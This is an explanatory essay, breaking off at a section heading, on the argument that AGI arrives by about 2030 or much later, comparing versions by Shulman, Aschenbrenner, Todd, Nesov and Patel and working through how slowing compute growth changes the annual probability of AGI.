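# The argument that AGI arrives by about 2030 or much later

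## The argument and the terms it uses

Several writers on AI argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, will probably arrive either by about 2030 or much later. The computing power used for AI is growing several-fold a year, and the research workforce is also growing quickly, though more slowly. Neither can keep growing this fast much beyond 2030. So on this view, the chance of AGI in any given year is unusually high until then and much lower afterwards.

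Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of numbers that developers adjust little by little until the system produces the right outputs. This process, called training, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Since about 2010, developers have improved AI systems largely by doing more arithmetic and finding methods that get more out of it. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, each tenfold increase in computing power for training has brought a steady gain across many tests. Forecasts of AI progress based on computing power rely on this regularity.

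The argument has five premises. "Effective compute" in them means computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

1. Some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, though nobody knows what amount.
2. Effective compute is now growing far faster than it did through most of AI's history.
3. That growth rests on money, chips, electricity and researchers, which cannot keep growing at this pace much past 2030.
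4. Nothing else takes over when they slow.
5. The annual chance of AGI (the probability that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before) follows the speed at which developers reach new levels of effective compute.

Conclusion: the annual chance is high now and drops after about 2030.

Premise 5 is the unusual one. Someone with no idea when AGI will come might spread their uncertainty evenly over the next several decades, so that no decade looks more likely than another. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of Situational Awareness that he used to think roughly this way but changed his mind. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI takes, so he now spreads his uncertainty over amounts of compute instead of over years. Developers are now increasing effective compute quickly. If that growth slows sharply later, each year will cover a smaller range of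 amounts and have a smaller chance of including the point at which AGI becomes possible.

Premise 1 can hold even if AGI needs new ideas as well as bigger computers, provided the ideas turn up as compute and research effort grow. 80,000 Hours expects that they will, based on the last few years. But if AGI depends on an insight that could come in any year, however big the computers are, then premise 5 fails and 2030 has no special significance. Premise 4 can fail too, most obviously if AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves before the human and industrial inputs run short.

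### Training compute and the compute stock

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps the standard datasets on this subject, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. 80,000 Hours uses a slightly lower figure, 4x.

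Both are very fast by historical standards. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems built between 1952 and 2022. Before deep learning became dominant around 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, or about 1.3x to 1.6x a year. Afterwards it doubled every 4 to 9 months, or about 2.5x to 8x a year. The evidence is good for at least the hardware half of premise 2.

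The compute stock is the total computing capacity installed for AI, including both training and use. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Training compute has grown faster because a single training run uses only part of the stock for part of the year, and developers have been using a larger share of it for longer.

Epoch AI found that the time frontier models spend in training has lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, however, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. 80,000 Hours attributes the gap between the two growth rates to developers devoting a larger fraction of all compute to training runs. The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled,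 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the same article's example of how long this could last, two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their holdings each year, while the total triples, hold about 80% of it within five years. Companies may also have some room to shift compute from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve customers.

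All of this slack is finite. Once developers have used it up, training compute can grow only as fast as the stock.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI. People easily mistake this figure for the growth rate of the stock. Sales add to the stock, so the stock grows even in a year when sales are flat. If sales keep rising at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate.

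### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and researchers keep improving it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given result halved about every 8 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which most people round to 3x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3x, by taking the fall in the price of running models at a given benchmark score and removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

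The 3x figure is uncertain even though two methods agree on it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, later surveyed the published estimates and found error bars running from 1.1x to 300x a year. His best guess is now about 10x, counting better data and the further training that models get after their initial round, and he gives an 80% chance to the range from 2x to 50x. The 3x figure is best treated as a convention for comparing different versions of the argument.

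Effective compute combines the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

Suppose a developer has 4x as much training compute as a year ago, and better methods make each operation 3x as effective. The result is the same as using 4 × 3 = 12 times the compute with last year's methods. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After one year of this growth, a model would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of actual training compute and have 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, measured in GPT-4-era operations. 80,000 Hours uses this growth rate of 12x a year.

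The multiplication is valid only if an efficiency gain is worth the same factor at every scale, which is doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of the modern design, the transformer, and of an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9x less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29x less to reach a harder one, which took more compute for both designs. If that pattern holds for frontier models, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from running the same few inventions with more compute, and that part would fade as compute growth did. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is tiny by current standards, so applying the result to frontier models is a large extrapolation.

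*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" for a different quantity, the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running AI researchers. The growth rates of that quantity do not belong in the formula above.

### Converting yearly multiples into orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase. Forecasters like to count in OOMs because AI performance has tended to improve by similar steps for each tenfold increase, whatever the starting point. The conversion is a base-10 logarithm:

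OOMs per year = log₁₀(yearly multiple)

Multiplying two growth rates is the same as adding their OOMs. Compute growing 4x a year adds 0.60 OOMs a year, and efficiency growing 3x a year adds 0.48. The total is 1.08 OOMs a year, which is the 12x given earlier.

| Yearly multiple | What grows at about this rate | OOMs a year | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | Effective compute, at 4x compute and 3x efficiency | 1.08 | 0.9 |
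| 5x | Training compute since 2020 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 3.55x | Largest training systems, 2022 to 2026 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 3.3x | Compute stock since 2022 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 3x | Algorithmic efficiency, conventional figure | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 1.4x | Price-performance of computing hardware | 0.15 | 6.8 |

The 3.55x comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, where Nesov estimates that the raw computing power of a frontier training system rises about 160-fold in the four years to 2026. He expects growth to slow to 1.4x a year when funding stops increasing. After that, growth comes only from improvements in price-performance, the computing capacity that one dollar buys. (Epoch AI's recent figure for chips is a little higher, 1.49x.) In OOMs, the rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.15 a year, nearly a factor of four. That would be about the pace of Moore's law in its heyday, which *Situational Awareness* puts at 1 to 1.5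 OOMs per decade.

That fourfold drop is in hardware alone. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year while efficiency keeps growing 3x a year, effective compute still grows 4.2x a year, or 0.62 OOMs, which is only about 40% slower than before. The annual chance of AGI would fall by much more than that only if research slowed too, which is why premise 3 lists researchers alongside chips and electricity.

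### Three claims that people run together

The five premises support only a falling annual chance of AGI. The popular version of the conclusion, "this decade or bust", is misleading. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the phrase in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) but took it back in the next sentence, saying he meant a "lower marginal probability per year". People often add two stronger claims: that the probability distribution over arrival dates has two separate peaks (is bimodal), and that AGI must be far off if it misses the window.

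Some invented numbers show the difference. If the annual chance is 10% for five years and 3% after that, the probability that AGI arrives in year one is 10%. For year five it is 6.6%, because there is a fair chance that AGI has already arrived by then. It drops to 1.8% in year six and then shrinks slowly. The distribution has one peak, at the start, and a long tail. Patel describes AGI timelines as "lognormal", which is also a curve with a single peak.

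A second peak requires the annual chance to start rising again. If it is 3% one year, it must exceed 3.09% the next for the later year to be the more likely date. The rise can be small, but something has to cause it, such as a new approach to AI that matures in the 2040s, and the premises include no such cause.

If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, the expected wait depends on how far the annual chance of its arrival falls. If that chance falls from 10% to 3%, the cumulative chance takes about 23 years to reach 50%, compared with nine or ten years if it falls only to 7%. The argument's premises are compatible with either. 80,000 Hours says that progress will slow gradually after 2028–2032, and treats as a real possibility a scenario in which AGI arrives in the early or middle 2030s, when growth is already past its peak.

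### What counts as AGI

Writers who agree on all five premises can still give dates several years apart because they mean different things by AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner defines it as an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he accepts that areas such as robotics may take longer. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also separates the arrival of AGI from its spread through the economy. In his post *My AI Opinions*, he expects that in most cases superhuman AI will exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

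Patel's forecasts fall on either side of 2030, depending on the threshold. He gave even odds that an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role by 2032.

The choice of definition matters more here than in a forecast with steady growth. Suppose a stricter definition of AGI requires ten times as much effective compute as a looser one. If effective compute grows 12x a year, developers cover the difference in eleven months. If hardware growth slows but research does not, effective compute grows 4.2x a year and they need about nineteen months. If growth in effective compute as a whole slowed to 1.4x a year, they would need nearly seven years.

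## Who has made the argument and how their versions differ

Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Benjamin Todd, Vladimir Nesov and Dwarkesh Patel have each made a version of the argument since 2023. All five think the computing power behind AI is growing unusually fast, and all but Shulman say this growth will probably slow around 2030. They differ over what will slow it, how sharply it will slow, and how much longer AGI will take if it hasn't arrived by then.

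### Forecasts from computing power before 2023

For decades, people have used trends in computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and extended the trend in computers to find when they would match it. He got 2028, as Patel recalls in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 podcast interview. Moravec's method gives an arrival date, but if computers keep improving at the usual rate, missing that date by a few years is no reason to expect a long wait.

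Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included a limit on spending in a 2020 report. She asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She based her estimates of the required compute on biology, for example on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, or the computation evolution needed to produce that brain. In the Bankless interview, Patel gives rough figures for these two of about 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP, sixteen OOMs apart. According to Hadshar, who summarised the report for the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra's model gives the probability that the required compute is attainable in a given year. Less compute is required as algorithms improve, and more becomes attainable as hardware gets cheaper and buyers become willing to spend more.

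Cotra derived her limit on spending from past megaprojects such as the Apollo programme. She supposed that the largest economy might devote 1% of its GDP to transformative AI for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, the run can cost at most 1% of one year's GDP. She assumed that spending on the largest run would rise from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025 (about 4x a year), then double every two years (about 1.4x a year) until it reached the limit in the early 2040s. After that, it would grow 3% a year, her figure for GDP growth. Increased spending accounts for about 6 of the 13 orders of magnitude that the model adds over 30 years, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a LessWrong post on the report.

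So Cotra's model already included a burst of growth followed by a slowdown. This affected her forecast only mildly, partly because she spread her uncertainty over so many orders of magnitude. The dates that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives for her report imply an annual chance of about 1% until 2031, nearly 3% from then until 2052, and 2% after that. The drop from 3% to 2% is much smaller than the one "this decade or bust" suggests.

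### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked Shulman why anyone should expect AI to get good enough to speed up AI research. Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the inputs were growing. He took his numbers from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Training compute had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took about 13 years, so each order of magnitude was taking about a quarter as long as before. Shulman concluded, "This is a period with a very elevated chance of AI per year."

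The near-even split overstates the recent period's share. At the 4x a year that 80,000 Hours uses, 13 years add about eight OOMs, which is closer to 40% of the total than to half. Growth would still be about three times as fast as it was before 2010, which is enough to support Shulman's conclusion.

His argument also depends on roughly how many OOMs are left. The low end of his range included amounts of computation that were very unlikely to be enough, such as what a fruit fly performs in one minute. The high end was the amount needed to rerun evolution by brute force. He was confident that developers could succeed with less, because they don't have to keep trying the same fatal mutations as evolution does. He expected the scale-up to cover about half of the remaining distance to the top of the range in "the next 10 years or so".

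Shulman identified spending as the input furthest above its historical trend, with budgets for large training runs doubling about every six months, but he didn't say what would end the scale-up or what to expect if it ended without AGI. An elevated chance of AGI now implies a lower chance later only if the growth stops, and he left that part of the argument to others.

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, which makes the argument in an addendum to its first chapter titled "It's this decade or bust". He changed his mind about singling out one decade because growth in effective compute is so uneven across decades. He expected it to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and by more than ten in the 2020s as a whole, far more than Moore's law ever delivered. But "after the early 2030s, we will face a slow slog". He also credits a similar chart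 by Matthew Barnett, which uses only compute and biological limits.

His best guess was growth of five orders of magnitude in four years, within a range of three to six. He thought physical compute would very likely grow a hundredfold by the end of 2027 and could plausibly grow a thousandfold, and he expected better algorithms to add another hundredfold. Together these make four orders of magnitude, or five if physical compute grows a thousandfold.

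Aschenbrenner's main contribution is the idea that this decade's gains can happen only once. He applies it to three inputs:

- **Spending.** A company that once balked at spending a million dollars on a model may own a computing cluster worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, a tenfold increase takes more than a century.
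- **Chips.** AI hardware has improved faster than Moore's law because designers have been adapting it to AI. They moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, tailored those to transformers, and cut the precision of the arithmetic from 64 or 32 bits to 8. By the end of the decade, Aschenbrenner expects, there will be little left to specialise.
- **Algorithms.** Companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on research and hired most of the best technical people. They can't multiply that effort again, so improvement should slow. He calls this the most uncertain part of his forecast.

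Developers keep all of these gains, including their enormous clusters and efficient chips, but can no longer multiply them at the same rate.

The text of the addendum is more cautious than its heading. Aschenbrenner writes that AGI "might be a long way out" if the scale-up doesn't produce it in the next five to ten years, which stretches the window to 2034. He says people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but insists that the mode, the single most likely year, should be late this decade or thereabouts. Someone who thinks AGI will probably take until 2045 could still agree with him about the mode.

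### What runs short, and when

Todd first published his 80,000 Hours guide in March 2025. He gives more weight than the others to the supply of researchers. As they make the easy discoveries, the next ones get harder, so a constant rate of progress takes an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has been doubling roughly every two years. Todd thinks the workforce can keep growing like this until the end of the decade, but that the pool of talent then starts to run out. He adds that researchers need compute for their experiments, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too.

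In Todd's version, AI companies therefore have to earn enough from each generation of models to pay for the next, and the models have to become useful researchers before the companies run out of human researchers. He writes that "the moment of truth will be around 2028–2032."

Todd's threshold is lower than AGI. He says the annual chance drops if developers haven't by then built AI that can contribute to AI research. In 2025 he suggested looking for the point at which AI makes a research team more than twice as productive. His later revision cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI tools have already made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. Coding is only part of research, so the estimate doesn't settle whether research teams have reached that point. But by Todd's definition, the race may end well before anyone builds AGI.

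Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* followed in May 2025. He counts only the raw compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and leaves out algorithmic efficiency. He expects frontier training systems to become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. He then expects growth to slow once spending stops rising, so that the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. If AI hasn't reached the crucial abilities by around 2030, he writes, "it might take a while. Possibly decades".

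The second 2,000-fold increase would also improve models less than the first, because developers will have used up the supply of text by then. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for any given piece of text. This design saves compute but needs more data. Nesov estimates that a model trained on the largest system of 2028 could use 1,400 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers might have to make do with 100 trillion, repeated 14 times. In the experiments he cites, repeating text about five times did little harm, but most of the benefit was gone by 15 repetitions.

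Nesov names two developments that would make this forecast wrong. AI could be such a commercial success that spending keeps rising, or reasoning training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, could create new and general abilities. In May 2025 he saw no public evidence that this training did more than bring out what a model had already learned from text. His doubt looks weaker now, at least for mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours, reasoning training now takes up most of the compute used to train models, and in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems. It is still unclear how well the method works where answers are hard to check.

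Readers of Nesov's essay argued for a later or milder slowdown. One accepted his view of compute but expected AI progress to lag behind it, because developers take time to learn to use bigger systems and can keep finding better algorithms with the compute they have. This reader thought that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Another took growing chip production into account and projected that compute would grow 1.56x a year after the slowdown, compared with Nesov's 1.4x. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22.

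Patel (2025) gives the shortest and bluntest version, in one paragraph of *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay from June 2025, two years after his interview with Shulman. He argues that training compute can't keep growing 4x a year beyond this decade, because of chips, power and the share of GDP it would take. After 2030 progress has to come mostly from algorithms, and researchers will have found the easy improvements there too, so "the yearly probability of AGI craters." In the interview with Bankless he put the limits slightly earlier, at 2028 or 2030 at the latest.

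The paragraph is hard to reconcile with the rest of Patel's essay, which is mainly about continual learning, the ability to improve on the job from feedback as a human employee does. Models lose most of what they pick up about a user's preferences when the session ends, and Patel sees no obvious way to fix this in current kinds of systems. Yet he gives even odds that AI will learn on the job by 2032, two years after the yearly chance of AGI is supposed to fall sharply. He reasons that seven years is a long time in AI, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years before he wrote.

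But compute grew very fast throughout those seven years, and by his own argument it will do so for only about five of the next seven. However, if continual learning needs an idea that more compute won't help anyone find, there is no reason to expect the chance of solving it to fall in 2030.

### What Todd changed in October 2026

Todd revised his guide nineteen months after he first published it. He kept the window at 2028–2032. He still claims that the annual chance of AGI falls substantially afterward and that progress will slow gradually, but he changed much of the reasoning around these claims.

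In 2025 he listed money first among the limits. Training runs ten times larger than those he expected in 2028 would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the big technology companies' annual profits. Since then, by his figures, the annual revenue of frontier AI companies has grown from over $10 billion to around $100 billion. He now thinks that even spending in the trillions could become affordable, and that making the chips is the harder problem.

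Chips have also become a more pressing limit because AI companies have less manufacturing capacity left to take over. In 2025 most of the best capacity still went into mobile phones, but by October 2026 AI companies had about half of it.

More revenue may do less to sustain the trend than this suggests. In 2025 Todd remarked that an AI industry earning trillions of dollars would probably have AGI already. If he was right, the money to keep scaling past 2030 would be available mainly if AGI had already arrived by then.

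The most important change for the argument is the size of the slowdown. In the first version, Todd wrote that if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. That is correct only if 50% is the growth of the two combined. At 12x a year, effective compute grows by 2.7 orders of magnitude in 2.5 years. If compute and efficiency each grow 50% a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year, or 0.35 orders of magnitude, and the same leap takes 7.7 years. In the revised guide, two years of progress might take five to seven if growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically. That is a slowdown of 2.5 to 3.5 times, which is consistent with the corrected calculation, while the original figure implied a slowdown of nearly six times.

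Todd also went from two scenarios to three. In the first version, either AI with transformative effects arrived by about 2030 or progress slowed, and he mentioned the cases in between only briefly. He now has a full middle scenario, in which progress starts to slow after 2029, but developers are close enough to automating coding that they probably still do it in the early 2030s. AGI could follow a year later or take up to another decade. In the long scenario, AI gets much better at well-defined tasks and the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

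He left the summary at the top almost unchanged. He writes that, "simplifying a bit", either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows significantly. This is more than a slight simplification, because in the middle scenario AGI could arrive after 2030 while progress is slowing.

### Where the versions disagree

| Version | What runs short | When | How sharp the drop is | What follows if AGI hasn't arrived | What the author concedes |
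|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel, June 2023 | Names nothing, but says spending is far above trend | Gives no end date; looks about ten years ahead | Gives no figure | Doesn't discuss it | His starting assumption is vague, and evidence from current AI can override it |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Spending, chip specialisation, easy algorithmic gains | End of the decade to the early 2030s | Progress "multiples slower" | A long, slow slog | Algorithms are hard to predict, and the median date is open to dispute |
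| Todd, 80,000 Hours, March 2025, revised October 2026 | Chips, electricity, researchers; money came first in 2025 | 2028–2032 | Gradual; two years of progress may take five to seven | AGI in the 2030s if developers are close, otherwise perhaps decades | High revenue might overcome the limits on chips and power |
| Nesov, *Slowdown After 2028*, May 2025 | Money and text | 2027–2029 | Training compute grows 3–4x more slowly | Possibly decades | Commercial success or better reasoning training would change the forecast |
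| Patel, June 2025 | Chips, power, share of GDP, then easy algorithmic gains | After 2030 | The yearly chance "craters" | A fairly normal world into the 2030s or even the 2040s | "Not really bust"; algorithms may hold more surprises outside deep learning |

Patel's word "craters" suggests a much sharper drop than Todd's gradual slowing, but Patel gives no figure. Todd and Nesov both estimate a roughly threefold slowdown, though Nesov's estimate covers only hardware and Todd's also includes algorithms. If the annual chance of AGI is proportional to the speed of progress, it falls to about a third of its earlier level, for example from 10% to a little over 3%. "Craters" describes that drop fairly if it happens within a year or two, but is misleading if it takes until 2035.

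Most of these five versions share data, so an error in it would affect most of them, and their rough agreement on dates should not be counted as five separate findings. Shulman, Aschenbrenner, Todd and Nesov all use trend data from Epoch AI or its researchers, and Patel's 4x a year is the same familiar growth rate. Todd also recommends Aschenbrenner's chapter as perhaps the most compelling case for rapid progress. Nesov comes closest to an independent check because he works from the cost and size of particular computing clusters, but he too relies on Epoch AI's trend for the years after the slowdown.

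They also set different thresholds for AGI, and Todd's is the lowest. By 2031, AI could have passed Todd's test within the window but not Patel's, which requires learning on the job, even if compute growth had slowed exactly as both expected.

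## From orders of magnitude to a probability for each year

A forecaster can use simple arithmetic to turn growth in effective compute into a probability of AGI in a particular year. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the effective compute of today's largest training runs and the amount that is enough for AGI. The forecaster spreads probability over the possible values of x, assigning some to the next OOM, some to the one after, and so on. The density at any point is the probability per OOM there.

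Premise 5 ties the arrival of AGI to the moment when developers reach x. The probability that AGI arrives in a given year is then whatever probability the forecaster placed on the stretch of OOMs that developers cover in that year:

probability for the year = density over OOMs × OOMs gained that year

If a forecaster puts 8% on the next OOM and developers take two years to cover it, the probability is 4% for each of those years. If the density varies over the stretch, the forecaster uses its average.

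The annual chance leaves out the OOMs that developers have already covered without success:

annual chance = probability for the year ÷ probability not yet used up

Premises 2 and 3 imply that developers will gain far fewer OOMs a year after about 2030. That number is a factor in both formulas, so both results will fall in roughly the same proportion unless the density jumps at the same time.

### Shulman's starting point

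The formulas require a probability distribution over orders of magnitude of compute. Shulman described one to Patel as the view he would have taken in the 2000s, before deep learning had produced much evidence. It ranged from the compute of an insect brain to the compute needed to rerun evolution by brute force. At the low end, engineers would have to beat biology by an enormous margin. He conceded that calculators do beat it by that much, but only because arithmetic is so well suited to fast, reliable circuits.

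At the high end, engineers have better methods than evolution did. Modern training calculates how changing each part of the network would affect the result. It also keeps the whole network from one step to the next, whereas evolution passes on its progress only through a small amount of DNA each generation.

He had no strong reason to favour one OOM over another between these ends, so he would have put some weight on 10²⁵ operations, some on 10³⁰, some on 10³⁵, and spread the rest around them. He called this a "pretty uniformish prior", a prior being the probabilities someone assigns before looking at the evidence. In 2005 nothing looked close to AGI, so he would then have lowered his probability for the next five or ten years.

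Under this prior, half of the probability lies on the first half of the remaining orders of magnitude. If the current scale-up covers that half, a forecaster has to give AGI about even odds of arriving during the scale-up, assuming that people can build AGI at all.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, works out a similar model with data up to 2020. It gives equal weight to each of the 20 OOMs from 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The upper end is Cotra's estimate for evolution, ten times Patel's rough figure. Davidson reserves a fifth of the probability for the possibility that AGI needs even more, which leaves 4% for each OOM.

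By 2020 developers had covered 2.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so 89% of the probability remained and the next OOM had a 4.5% chance of being enough. Davidson assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. If the largest training run that year cost $100 million, developers would have covered another 3.3 OOMs since 2020, and his model gives a 15% chance of AGI by then. If it cost $100 billion, they would have covered another 6.3, and the chance would be 29%. His definition also requires AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work, which is a stricter test than most.

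### Example A: every order of magnitude equally likely

If effective compute has grown 12x a year since GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, the largest runs had reached about 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2026, measured in GPT-4-era operations. That is 12 OOMs short of 10⁴¹. Suppose x is equally likely to lie anywhere in those 12 OOMs, so each has an 8.3% chance of containing it. Suppose also that developers gain 1 OOM a year through 2029 and 0.25 a year after that.

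The first growth rate is close to the 1.08 OOMs a year implied by 4x annual growth in compute and 3x annual progress in algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, based on two families of openly available models, which would raise the combined rate to 1.15 OOMs a year.

The rate after 2029, 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, is more debatable. Cheaper hardware supplies about 0.15 of that, leaving only 0.10 for algorithms, which would then improve about 1.3x a year instead of 3x. Total growth would slow fourfold, a little more than Todd expects.

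By the start of 2030 developers have covered four of the 12 OOMs, so the probability that AGI has arrived is 33%. At the start of 2029 nine OOMs remain and developers cover one of them that year, so the chance of AGI arriving that year is 1/9, or 11%. In 2030 eight remain and developers cover a quarter of one, so the chance falls to 0.25/8, or 3%. Reaching the halfway point takes two more OOMs, or eight years at the slower rate, which puts the median arrival date at the start of 2038.

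If 2030 comes without AGI, eight OOMs will remain. Covering half of them will take sixteen years, so the median moves to 2046. This is where the "or much later" in the argument comes from. If just one year, 2026, passes without AGI, the median moves from the start of 2038 to the start of 2040, because the extra half an OOM falls in the slow period.

The drop in 2030 depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would still grow by 0.62 OOMs a year and the annual chance in 2030 would be nearly 8%.

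### Example B: a requirement near the middle of the range

Now keep the same growth but suppose that x is probably somewhere in the middle. Let it follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 6 OOMs and a standard deviation of 2. There is then about a two-thirds chance that x lies between 4 and 8. The density is:

density at x = 0.1995 × e^(−(x − 6)²/8)

At the end of 2029 developers reach x = 4, where the density is 12% per OOM. They are still gaining 1 OOM a year, so the probability of AGI accumulates at 12% a year. Then growth slows to 0.25 OOMs a year and the rate drops to 3% a year. But the density keeps rising until x = 6, where it is 20% per OOM. Developers get there at the start of 2038, when the rate reaches 5% a year. After that it declines, so the distribution over dates has two peaks.

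The table gives totals for whole calendar years. Example B shows 9.2% for 2029 because the rate reaches 12% only at the end of that year.

| Year | A: probability for the year | A: annual chance | B: probability for the year | B: annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2029 | 8.3% | 11.1% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| 2030 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 2034 | 2.1% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
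| 2038 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 2046 | 2.1% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 17.9% |

The median date is the start of 2038 in both examples, but Example B gives only a 16% chance of AGI by 2030, half as much as Example A. The period when the annual chance is low is also much shorter in Example B. By 2038 the annual chance is back to its 2029 level, although compute is still growing slowly. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the median wait from then is sixteen years in Example A and less than ten in Example B.

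The slowdown sharply lowers the annual chance of AGI in both cases, but how long it stays low depends on how much compute the forecaster thinks AGI needs and how confident they are in that estimate.

### When a slowdown produces two peaks

Example A has the same slowdown as Example B but no second peak. From 2030 on, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year. The chance that it arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises slowly as the remaining range shrinks, but this only offsets the growing chance that it arrived earlier.

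If the density over OOMs has a single hump and growth slows once, two peaks require that the density is still rising when growth slows. Growth must also slow quickly enough to outweigh that rise for a while. The probability per year is the density multiplied by the speed (OOMs gained per year), so it falls only when:

proportional fall in speed per year > speed × proportional rise in density per OOM

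In Example B, the density is rising at a rate of 50% per OOM when the slowdown comes. Developers are gaining 1 OOM a year at that point, so the probability dips only if their speed is falling at a rate of more than 50% a year. A gradual slowdown could fall short of that rate and leave only one peak.

The forecaster also has to be fairly confident about the amount of compute. If the standard deviation in Example B is 4 OOMs instead of 2, the rate after the slowdown only rises from 2.4% to 2.7% a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* notes that Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 OOMs. Anyone that unsure should expect the yearly probability to stay nearly flat for a long time after 2030.

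Two peaks can arise without any slowdown if the density has two humps, as it would for someone who thinks AGI needs either slightly more compute than developers use now or close to evolution's total, with little probability in between. The growth of compute gives no support for this belief about AI.

Patel's word "lognormal" doesn't fit the spread of dates in either example. A lognormal curve falls smoothly into its long tail, but Patel says the yearly chance "craters". The lognormal curve that matches Example A's probabilities of one third by the start of 2030 and one half by the start of 2038 has an annual chance that falls only from 5.7% in 2029 to 4.9% in 2030. It also puts about 16% of the probability on 2026 alone.

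The word "lognormal" does describe the required effective compute in Example B, because the number of OOMs follows a normal distribution. Patel may have meant only that the tail is long, which is also true in the examples.

### Why give every order of magnitude the same weight?

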